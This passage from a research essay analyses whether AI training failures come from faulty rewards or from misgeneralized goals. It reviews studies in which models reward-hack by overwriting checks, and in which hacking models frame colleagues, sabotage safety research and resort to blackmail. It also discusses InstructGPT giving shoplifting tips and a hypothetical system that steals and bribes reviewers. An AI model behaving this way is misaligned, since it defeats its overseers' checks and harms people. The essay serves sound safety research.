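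Continued training can fail because the model produces too few answers that aren't hacks, which has little to do with how deeply the habit is rooted. All three of the reinforcement learning studies used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group is a hack, a corrected reward gives them all the same low score, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Khalifa and colleagues sampled eight answers per puzzle. If a model hacks 85% of the time, independently on each answer, about 27% of its groups contain only hacks. At 99%, the share is about 92%. A larger penalty doesn't help in those groups, because it lowers every score equally.

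A reward for finishing the race would have no effect on the boat if it never leaves the lagoon, just as reward changes have no effect in levels an agent never visits. Removing the points for repeated targets would change its training rewards immediately.

If continued training with the corrected reward works, the experimenter also needs a control run that continues for the same time with the old reward, because some habits may fade or change with any further training. A full comparison would use the same prompts in four runs, applying the old and the corrected reward each to a fresh model and to one that already hacks, but none of these studies ran all four.

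A new training run that changes only the reward, such as Wong and colleagues' penalty arm, shows that the old reward was needed for the failure, given that model and those tasks. It does not show how far the repair extends. Wong and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of loophole, varying only the name of the checking function. On Khalifa and colleagues' other benchmarks, the hacks took a different form from those in the puzzles, and the repair was partial. So a model that stops exploiting one grader may still exploit another whose weakness the corrected reward did not cover.

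## Language-model studies that compare both changes

Most of the coding experiments above corrected the reward without changing the tasks. A few language-model studies compare correcting the feedback with changing the training data. Most of these studies train a model to copy example answers instead of rewarding it, which makes both changes easy to apply but also alters what each one means.

### Preventing the hacks or widening the safety training

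The best-known comparison is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told models about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. Models that learned to hack also began to misbehave outside coding, reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny set out to reproduce this result in their open environment.

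MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave such models ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the models behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with tools. Chat prompts are like the levels of the two-ended game with the coin at the far right, because "behave well" and "behave well in chat" earn the same reward on every chat prompt.

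*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes three remedies for the wider misbehaviour that appeared after a model learned to hack its training tasks. Two of them match the two interventions. Stopping the model from hacking removes the reward for the bad behaviour, and making the safety training more diverse extends it beyond chat. The third, telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, prevented the wider misbehaviour most reliably, even though the model still hacked.

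Preventing hacks changes what the coding tasks reward, while diversifying the safety training changes the prompts in a later stage and leaves the faulty coding reward in place. Either remedy can work because the misbehaviour must both arise in the coding tasks and survive through a gap in the safety training.

Outside researchers have tested the first remedy on open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. They scored each model by its average rate of misbehaviour over six tests.

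In the runs where models knew the hacks only from invented documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, and their misbehaviour scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the misbehaviour came from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague for misconduct. The worst run did so 65% of the time, accounting for nearly 11 of its 12.8 points. The larger Olmo model clearly misbehaved more than its counterpart with the hacks disabled. The difference was less certain for the smaller model because its comparison model had also drifted slightly toward misbehaviour. When the researchers combined the documents with hints in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack and its misbehaviour score fell.

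Disabling the hacks therefore prevents hacking, but how much other misbehaviour it prevents depends on the model. Some of the misbehaviour also came from the invented documents, which alone raised the score in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. Correcting the coding reward could not have undone that increase.

Evidence for changing the training distribution comes mainly from Anthropic. In a 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems, the company reports that adding more alignment training environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test the models had not trained on. Other work gives reason to expect limits. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models that imitate a safe teacher with models that imitate one that ignores safety. Both learned their training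 tasks about equally easily, but the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks much less well. If that holds generally, safety training has to cover a large share of the situations that matter, and adding a few kinds of task may not be enough.

### Good answers to the same prompts or to other prompts

A smaller study comes closer to applying both changes to one fault. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) studies what to do with harmful examples in fine-tuning data, which a model learns to imitate after its main training. In one experiment, the harmful examples are reward hacks from an existing dataset of tasks that a model can game, each with a hacking answer and an honest one.

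Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 hacking answers mixed with 605 harmless examples, and then repeated the training with 151 of the hacking examples, a quarter of them, treated in different ways:

- left in the data;
- deleted;
- replaced by the honest answers to the same prompts;
- deleted, with 151 honest answers to other prompts from the same dataset added.

Epifano trained three models per arm with different random seeds and tested each on 150 new tasks, with two answers per task. A language model, gpt-5.6-luna, scored how much each answer gamed its task, from 0 to 100.

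| Training data | Average hacking score | Answers scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.9 | 12% |
| All hacks left in | 63.5 | 71% |
| A quarter deleted | 63.3 | 71% |
| A quarter replaced, same prompts | about 42 | 39% |
| A quarter replaced, other prompts | about 41 | 36% |

Deleting a quarter of the hacks had no measurable effect, while either kind of replacement undid about half of the damage. This is likely because every gameable task left after the deletion still came with a hack, whereas after either replacement a quarter of the gameable tasks came with an honest answer.

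The two replacements differ by about one point, but with three runs per arm, a moderate difference cannot be ruled out. Epifano would have called the arms equivalent within a very wide margin of 21.3 points either way. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for same-prompt replacement against deletion runs from 7.9 to 34.0 points. Epifano had also decided beforehand that a success must undo at least half of the original rise in hacking. The result fell short by about a third of a point, so the paper lists it as unresolved.

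Same-prompt replacement corresponds to a reward correction because the model gets different feedback on the same prompts. Other-prompt replacement corresponds to a distribution change because it adds new situations to the data. The analogy fails in several ways, though.

A true distribution intervention keeps the old rule for giving feedback, which here was "copy the hack". Under that rule, 151 new gameable prompts would have come with 151 more hacks, and there would be no reason to expect that to help. Epifano's new prompts came with honest answers, so this arm changed the feedback as well as the prompts. The only arm that changed the prompts alone was deletion, which failed.

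A corrected reward function would also apply to every task and to every answer the model tries. Epifano corrected a quarter of the examples and left 454 hacks in place. Reinforcement learning with feedback that favoured hacking three times out of four would push a model toward hacking every time, because hacking would have the higher average reward. Imitation tends to reproduce the mixture of behaviours in the data, so correcting only some of the examples can still partly repair the model's behaviour.

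Imitation can also correct a model that always hacks, because the data contains honest answers even if the model would never have produced them.

Another reason for caution about the near-tie between the two replacements is that the dataset's tasks come from 34 templates, with many near-duplicates, and the "other" prompts came from the same templates. The equivalent in CoinRun would be new levels that looked a lot like the old ones. The results of the two replacements might have differed more with prompts of a different kind.

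The two changes had somewhat different effects in Epifano's main experiment, which used bad medical advice instead of hacks. Models fine-tuned on such advice also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. With all the bad advice left in, the judge scored 28.5% of coherent answers to 56 open questions as misaligned. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice lowered the rate to 26.8%. Deleting that quarter and adding correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 23.1%, and correcting the original answers lowered it to 19.5%. In a second batch of three runs, correcting the original answers again lowered the rate more than using other questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

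Adding good answers on other subjects can also reduce the wider misbehaviour without repairing the original fault. Epifano left all the bad medical advice in place and added careful answers to questions about home improvement, bicycles and similar subjects. The misalignment rate fell to 22.7%, a reduction about two thirds as large as the one from correcting the medical answers. But the model's medical advice improved by only 3 points out of 100, compared with 17 when Epifano corrected the advice itself. Judged by the misalignment rate alone, the repair would have seemed mostly successful.

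Epifano also tried to repair models that had already learned the bad advice. A short round of further training on corrected answers to the original questions cut the rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions cut it to 2.5%. Ordinary chat examples cut it to 14.9%, so about half of the improvement came from further training of any kind. The rest came from training on correct medical answers, and it made almost no difference whether they answered the original questions.

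### Changing prompts and answers separately

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, varies prompts and answers more systematically. It studies three unwanted traits that Gemini 3 Flash picks up from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which it imitates example answers: doubting that the year is really 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly says it is wrong.

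The team trained the pre-fine-tuning version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of another model, Olmo 3. They kept the prompts fixed and varied which teacher model had written the answers. The student still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly did neither when trained on the answers from Olmo's own data, so those two traits depend on the answers. Distress fell when the prompts changed, whichever teacher wrote the answers, so it seems to depend on the prompts.

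The same failure in a model can thus call for correcting the answers in one case and changing the prompts in another, even within a single training run. The conclusion about distress is weaker than the other two because the team tested only three of the four combinations of old and new prompts with old and new answers. It did not train on Gemini's original prompts with another teacher's answers, which might have removed the distress too. The team also suspects that the Olmo prompts may leave open how the model should behave when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

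They then looked for small groups of prompts responsible for a trait. For doubts about the date, these were the 734 prompts where a teacher's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. Switching only these prompts to the other teacher's answers removed the trait, but dropping them had almost no effect, because related behaviour in the remaining examples seemed to be enough to teach it. This agrees with Epifano's finding for hacks and with *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, in which deleting suspect examples often did no better than deleting random ones.

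### Why did InstructGPT help a shoplifter?

Shah and colleagues describe a case where the choice of repair depends on a fact that nobody outside the project could check. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. It gave detailed tips, such as choosing a poorly watched corner of the shop and switching bar codes. Its developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless.

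*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes training a language model in three steps. Hired labelers first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Labelers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The language model was then trained by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model.

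Shah and colleagues offer two possible explanations of the shoplifting answer. The first is that harmful requests may have been rare in training, so "give an informative answer" earned the same reward as "give an informative answer unless the request is harmful", and the model learned the simpler goal. That would be goal misgeneralization, and the fix would be to add harmful requests to the training prompts.

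But the labeling instructions used during training prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, so labelers may have favored the informative answer to a would-be thief. That would be reward misspecification, and the fix would be to give the labelers new instructions and have them rank the answers again.

A little arithmetic puts the two explanations on one scale. Suppose that a share α of training prompts are harmful requests, and that labelers prefer a refusal to a helpful answer in a share q of their comparisons on those prompts. If the preferred answer earns 1 and the other earns 0, the average lead of a model that refuses harmful requests over one that answers them is

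$$\alpha\,(2q-1)$$

Adding prompts changes α, and relabelling changes q. With q at 0.9, refusing leads by 0.008 when α is 1% and by 0.08 when α is 10%. With q at 0.3, refusing trails by 0.004 when α is 1% and by 0.04 when α is 10%. Whether adding prompts helps or hurts therefore depends on whether q is above or below one half.

One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues privately that the rewards on such prompts were probably noisy, with some labelers preferring the harmful answer and others not. That would put q near one half. The lead would then be close to zero however many harmful prompts the training contained, and more data would not help until the instructions were clearer. Shah and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether this was goal misgeneralization.

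Anyone with access to the training data could settle such a question by counting the harmful prompts and looking at the rankings. Researchers at the company Goodfire did something similar in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* for OLMo 2 7B, whose developers publish its data. The model refused harmful requests before preference training but complied with many of them afterwards if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. This training stage used 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as accepted and the other as rejected.

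The researchers ranked the pairs by how strongly they pushed the model toward harmful behaviour. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. Many of the harmful requests in the data were mislabelled. Swapping the labels on the top 30,000 pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 78%, and deleting them cut it by 63%. Epifano notes that swapping beat deleting only at this size, not at the two smaller ones.

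Deletion worked much better here than it did on Epifano's hacks. The formula provides a possible explanation, though neither study tests it. Other pairs in the OLMo data had the refusal marked as accepted, so removing the mislabelled pairs raised q among the rest. In Epifano's data every gameable task came with a hack, so deleting some of them left q at zero.

### A new labelled prompt changes two things

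A developer who collects new harmful prompts and pays people to rank the answers makes both repairs to InstructGPT at once, because of how this kind of training uses prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues used three sets of prompts, with about 13,000 for the example answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The last set had no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. Adding harmful prompts to only that set, with the reward model frozen, would change the training distribution without changing the reward.

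Adding ranked prompts to the second set changes the reward function itself, because the reward model learns from the new rankings and its scores can then shift on old prompts as well as new ones. This can be the repair that matters even when every human ranking was correct. If the labelers had ranked almost no answers to harmful requests, the reward model would have had to extrapolate its scores on such requests from harmless prompts. A model trained on those scores could learn to help thieves, and the reward would look faulty because of a gap in the data.

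The new rankings also depend on the instructions labelers have at the time. A developer alarmed by the shoplifting answer would probably not keep asking labelers to put helpfulness first, so the new rankings would follow a different standard from the old ones. If labelers also wrote example refusals, the first stage of training would change too. Any later improvement could come from the added harmful prompts in reinforcement learning, from more accurate reward scores on them, or from the model copying the example refusals.

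Retraining the reward model does not guarantee an improvement either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model with extra data aimed at specific exploits that a language model had found. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data. When a language model trained against it, quality on a separate evaluation first rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, the same pattern as before the retraining. The language model probably found other exploits that the added data did not cover.

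## Why the two interventions are confused, and what a repair proves

A developer who adds newly ranked prompts to a language model's training changes the reward and the data together. In CoinRun the two are separate in the code, but people still confuse them, mostly because moving the coin changes the rewards the agent receives. Someone who saw only the rewards reaching the learning algorithm would notice that running right earned less reward than before, but couldn't tell whether an experimenter had rewritten the reward function or moved some coins.

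Researchers can tell the two interventions apart by recording the new training run, including what the agent did in each level, and scoring the recording with the old reward function. If every reward matches the one given in training, only the training distribution changed. Any mismatch means the reward function changed too.

### Words that cover both changes

"Retraining" and "changing the environment" can each describe either intervention. For example, *Steering RL Training* describes its runs with the loophole closed as training in a "no-loophole environment". But closing the loophole changes the reward for an answer that overwrites the checking function, even when the programming problem is the same. By the recording check, closing the loophole is therefore a reward intervention, apart from the small change to the prompt.

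"Correct reward" is ambiguous in a more harmful way. It can mean that the reward function is right everywhere, or only that it was right in the situations the agent visited during training. CoinRun's reward is correct in both senses, while the reward for the robot whose designer never thought of lava is correct only in the second. Both designers can truthfully say that the training rewards were correct, but new levels would repair only the CoinRun agent.

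Learned reward models also make it ambiguous whether the reward was correct. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes a developer with a perfect reward signal that is too expensive to use throughout training. The developer trains a reward model to imitate it, but the model is wrong in some unfamiliar situations, and the agent exploits the errors. The reward was correct if "the reward" means the perfect signal, and faulty if it means the reward model that scored the agent.

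Even careful writers describe one problem in the vocabulary of the other. After their maze agent chose a yellow gem over a red line, Langosco and colleagues suggested that more varied levels might be needed to "specify" the intended behaviour. The wording is natural, but it makes a distribution intervention sound like a correction to the reward.

### When the right answer is always option A

A language-model experiment that closely resembles CoinRun shows how a label can mislead. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into four-option questions. They trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of these questions, with the correct answer always in position A. The reward was right on every training question, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned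 the same reward. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same questions with the answers shuffled.

They tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers. After the biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A about 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, roughly what always choosing A would achieve. The copies trained on shuffled answers chose A about 33% of the time and got about 67% right. The effect varied between models, and the larger Qwen models stayed accurate despite the biased training.

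Some of the failing models could still do the maths. A second model judged that the reasoning supported the correct solution but the final choice was wrong in about 66% of the biased Qwen2.5-3B's answers. A stricter automatic check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found this in about 19%. Either result suggests that the model kept some of its skill and applied it to the wrong goal.

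Mishra and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralization, but their title uses the term "reward hacking", which much of the language-model literature applies to the broader family of failures. A reader who relied on the title might rewrite a reward that contained no errors.

To repair the biased models, the researchers kept the reward and trained them for another 200 steps on shuffled answers. The models recovered unevenly. On 50 general-knowledge questions, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, compared with 24–32% for copies trained on shuffled answers from the start. These rates are rough because the test is small. Still, training on the same shuffled questions taught a fresh model the intended goal but only partly repaired a biased one, so a failed distribution intervention doesn't show that the reward was at fault.

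### Where the specification ends

Many researchers call reward misspecification an "outer" alignment failure and goal misgeneralization an "inner" one. They agree on how to classify the racing boat that circled for points, and mostly agree on CoinRun, but they disagree on harder cases. A story from Shah and colleagues shows why.

In the story, a company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers compare pairs of requests, a reward model learns from their choices, and the company merges the requests that are good enough. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge", and at first the best way to do that is to write useful code. Later, it breaks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to merge its requests regardless of their contents. Shah and colleagues use the story to illustrate goal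 misgeneralization, though they consider its details implausible. To keep the classification clean, suppose that the programmers judged every training request correctly.

Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers have in mind, the one they use to build the system, and the one that best describes its behaviour. A gap between the first two is misspecification, and a gap between the last two is misgeneralization. A practical way to tell these apart is to score the bad behaviour with the original reward function. Langosco and colleagues use this test, and Ngo (2022) starts from it in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. It works very well for games, where anyone can run the reward code on a new level.

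No such code exists for the bribed programmers. If the company built the system to write requests that a programmer finds useful, bribed merges earn no reward and the failure is misgeneralization, but if it built the system to get requests merged, they earn full reward and the failure is misspecification. Both purposes fit every reward the system received in training. Ngo sees the same difficulty whenever the new situation is very different from training, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it.

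Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by whether the model received correct feedback on its training data. The best argument for this definition is that a reward the model never received could not have influenced it, so a guess about what that reward would have been shouldn't decide what went wrong. The definition also points to a remedy, which is to fix the feedback if it was bad, and to diversify the training data or change how the model generalizes if it was good. Under this definition, the pull-request failure counts as misgeneralization because the programmers' feedback was correct.

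The verdict depends on what counts as good feedback, though. Suppose the system wrote useful code only because useful code got merged. Feedback that rewards useful code is good by an ordinary standard, but not by one that requires the code to be written for the right reasons. Mixed cases also require judgment, such as whether to blame the feedback if programmers had wrongly approved 1% of the training requests.

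Ngo proposes handling such mixtures better by asking how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is outer if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and inner if the model's inductive biases favoured the misbehaviour so strongly that changing the rewards would hardly help. Researchers can sometimes estimate this by tracing behaviour back to training examples. In the OLMo 2 data, for instance, swapping the labels on a small share of the answer pairs removed most of the harmful behaviour, which suggests an outer failure.

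In the pull-request story, the system's code was useful whether it was seeking merges or trying to help. No reward based on the code alone could have separated the two goals, so the failure was inner. But Ngo notes that developers may one day be able to reward a network for its internal activity as well as its output. The same failure would then count as outer, because a better reward could have prevented it. Ngo welcomes this because turning inner failures into more visible outer ones is a step toward fixing them. It is awkward for explaining past failures, though, because the explanation depends on which training methods exist.

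In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger (2020) calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. "Infinite data" includes everything the model will ever encounter, in training or afterwards. A designer can therefore assess a reward function before training anything. By this definition, CoinRun's reward is outer aligned, because an agent that is optimal for it in every possible level always fetches the coin, but the boat's reward is not.

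Hubinger classifies CoinRun-type failures as failures of "objective robustness" and reserves "inner alignment" for models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. In the pull-request story, whether the reward passes again depends on how one describes it. A reward for useful code passes, but a reward for each click on "merge" fails because an optimal model would bribe people to click.

Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argues that training optimizes average reward over the training distribution, so the designers' specification consists of both the reward function and the distribution. On this view, if a policy is optimal by that standard and still behaves badly after deployment, the designers specified the wrong thing. Friedl and colleagues' definition of an ambiguous environment fits this well, because whether two goals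 tie depends on the environment as well as on the goals.

By Wentworth's standard, the original CoinRun training was badly specified, and moving some of the coins repaired the specification. The pull-request failure is also a specification failure by the same standard, however one describes the reward, because seeking merges was optimal in training. The other classifications here depend more on how one describes the reward.

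Ngo objected in the comments that training can never match deployment exactly, so this definition would count almost every deployment failure as an outer failure. Wentworth replied that learning methods can be robust to some changes. He later added a note accepting that treating generalization error separately is reasonable, though he found the usual names misleading.

Wentworth's definition also has an odd consequence for rare levels. When the cheese was always in the corner during training, going to the corner was an optimal policy, so the fault lay in the specification. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere in 1% of levels, the mouse still went to the corner, but that policy was no longer optimal. Under Wentworth's definition, the fault would now be imperfect optimization. Yet the behaviour and the reward function are the same in both cases, and adding more levels with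 the cheese elsewhere repairs both.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* (2024) traces such disputes to a failure to state which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. Its example is a question-answering system that kidnaps people and makes them ask it easy questions. Some people feel that the reward should have penalized kidnapping, and others feel that a system trained on correct rewards for answers should have learned not to kidnap anyone. The post recommends deciding beforehand how to divide these responsibilities.

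Bribery also raises the question of whether the system has tampered with its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, while Ngo puts it in a separate category.

The company in the story needs to change both its training tasks and its reward, whichever label it chooses. If it adds tasks in which the system could bribe a reviewer but keeps rewarding clicks, it will train the system to bribe. If it hires reviewers who can't be bribed but keeps the old tasks, every training reward will stay the same. The need for both changes, as in the two-ended game with a wrong reward and no coins on the branch, follows from the rewards the system would receive, whatever the original specification was.

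### From a cure to a cause

Fixing an agent by changing its reward doesn't prove that the old reward was faulty. In the Keys and Chests game, for example, the reward function gives 1 for each chest and nothing for keys, which is exactly what the designers wanted, yet the agent learned to hoard keys. An experimenter could try to fix this by subtracting 0.2 from the reward for each key.

In a level with ten keys and three chests, an agent that collects all ten keys before opening the last chest loses only about 0.03 to discounting under the original reward, if the detour takes 30 steps. With the charge, the agent loses a further 1.4 on the seven useless keys. If such levels make up 1% of training, the charge raises the average loss from hoarding from about 0.0003 to about 0.014 per level. To get the same effect with the original reward, an experimenter would have to make those levels almost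 half of training.

The charge could therefore stop the hoarding even though the original reward was correct. It would make the reward slightly less accurate, because the designers don't object to keys, and at a charge above 1 the agent would do best to open no chests. Nobody has run this experiment, and the figures only follow from the rules of the game. Some levels must also have surplus keys for the charge to penalize hoarding more than sensible play. If every key opens a chest, both incur the same charge, though it might still change which one the agent learns.

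A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that finding the right training data can be harder than switching to another acceptable objective that is easier to learn. When that is true, changing the reward is the easier way to fix an inner failure.

A distribution intervention can likewise reduce a failure caused by a faulty reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that training on easier coding problems slowed reward hacking and made it less common. The researchers doubled training from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the models were just learning to hack more slowly, and the hacking rates barely changed.

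A likely reason is that a model gains less from hacking when it can already solve the problems honestly. Suppose passing the tests earns 1, failing earns 0 and a hack always passes. Hacking then raises the average reward by 0.7 for a model that solves 30% of the problems honestly, but by only 0.1 for one that solves 90%. Easier problems can therefore make a faulty reward look sound, and the hacking may return when the problems get harder.

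Failed repairs are also ambiguous. Adding new levels may fail because there are too few of them, as in the 1% cheese levels, or because the reward in them is wrong. Changing the reward may fail because the training levels never trigger the part that changed.

Some failures fit neither diagnosis. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* challenges the common assumption that a model which hacks in deployment must have been rewarded for similar hacks in training. Its main model hacked more after training only on honest answers, probably because of the reasoning that came with them. Commenters asked for a run trained on the answers without the reasoning, which would test this explanation directly.

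A repair is still evidence about the cause, but the evidence is weaker if the same repair would often work when the cause was different. For example, suppose a new reward repairs 90% of agents whose old reward was faulty and 50% of those whose old reward was fine. An experimenter who initially thinks both causes are equally likely should raise the probability of a faulty reward from 50% to 64% if the repair works, and lower it to 17% if it fails. In this invented example, a failure is more informative than a success because the repair often works in either case.

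### Retraining four ways

An experimenter can learn much more by making each change separately and then both together. This takes four training runs, one for each combination of old or new reward and old or new levels. In the two-ended game, for example, suppose the new levels raise the share with the coin on the branch by ten percentage points. If the old reward was for reaching the far right, the new one is for the coin. If the old reward was already for the coin, the new one gives 5 instead of 1 for a coin on the branch.

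The table gives the average lead of "go to the coin" over "go right", and a negative number means that "go right" earns more.

| Original fault | Neither changed | New reward only | New levels only | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reward, coin never on the branch | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Correct reward, coin on the branch in 2% of levels | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Wrong reward, coin on the branch in 10% of levels | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
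| Wrong reward, coin never on the branch | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose training reliably finds "go to the coin" only when its lead is above 0.05. Each fault then gives a different pattern of successes. In the top row, which is CoinRun's case, the agent recovers in both runs with new levels. In the second row, it recovers with new levels, the new reward, or both, so an experimenter who tried only the new reward would probably blame the original reward, which was correct. In the third row, it recovers in both runs with the new reward. In the last row, it recovers only with new levels and the new reward together.

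The patterns are less distinct when the changes are small. If the reward is wrong and the coin lies on the branch in 2% of levels, correcting the reward gives a lead of only 0.02. Such a small lead might not affect training, and the experimenter would then see the same pattern as in the last row. It would help to vary both the share of new levels and the size of the reward. The CoinRun sweep varied only the share of new levels.

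The four runs, including the one with neither change, are comparable only if the experimenter holds everything else fixed, such as the network, the algorithm, the number of training steps and the starting point.

A repair also needs to be tested with several random seeds. *Steering RL Training* reports that repeated runs of the same repair gave different outcomes, and concludes that repetition is critical to judging a repair. Mishra and colleagues saw similar variation in their recovered Qwen2.5-1.5B models, where the automatic check found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in an average of 17.8% of answers, with a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points between seeds.

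The old reward function also needs a definite value in the new levels. A game's code supplies one, but human raters may change their standards on unfamiliar cases. The experimenter can write down the old instructions or freeze the old reward model before building the new tasks, and use that version in every run labelled "old reward". If a reward model replaces an expensive signal, scoring a sample of answers from the new tasks with both would show whether the reward model goes wrong there.

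Changing the reward also changes which parts of the same levels the agent sees, and the agent may improve because of that experience. The experimenter can measure this effect, but not remove it, by recording the situations each agent visits. Multiplying every reward by five can also alter learning, even if it leaves the best policy unchanged. The experimenter should therefore keep the typical size of the rewards similar across runs or add a run that changes only their size.

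Adding new levels requires its own control, because an agent might improve from more varied levels in general rather than from the coin having moved. A further run could vary something irrelevant, such as the background colour, by a similar amount. The shuffled questions of Mishra and colleagues avoid this problem because they keep the same questions and options as the biased ones and change only the position of the right answer.

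All the agents should face the same tests, scored by the intended goal rather than the reward each agent trained on. The tests should include ordinary levels, the kind of distinguishing level used in training, and a kind no agent has seen. A separate measure of skill is also useful, since changing an agent's goal won't be enough if it can't reach the coin.

These experiments would not take much compute by current standards. Five seeds for each of the four combinations would require 20 runs. If they were CoinRun runs of the size Langosco and colleagues used, they would take about 600 hours in total on one graphics processor. The coding runs in *Steering RL Training* each took about three hours on four processors, so 20 of them would take about 240 processor-hours.

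Mishra and colleagues have already run the two combinations that use the old reward. To complete the design, someone could add a reward for choosing the option that matches the number in the model's own reasoning. On the biased questions, the correct number is always in option A, so a model that solves the problem and then always picks A would earn the full reward. The theory therefore predicts that this reward might preserve the model's maths but would not by itself teach it to look for the matching option.
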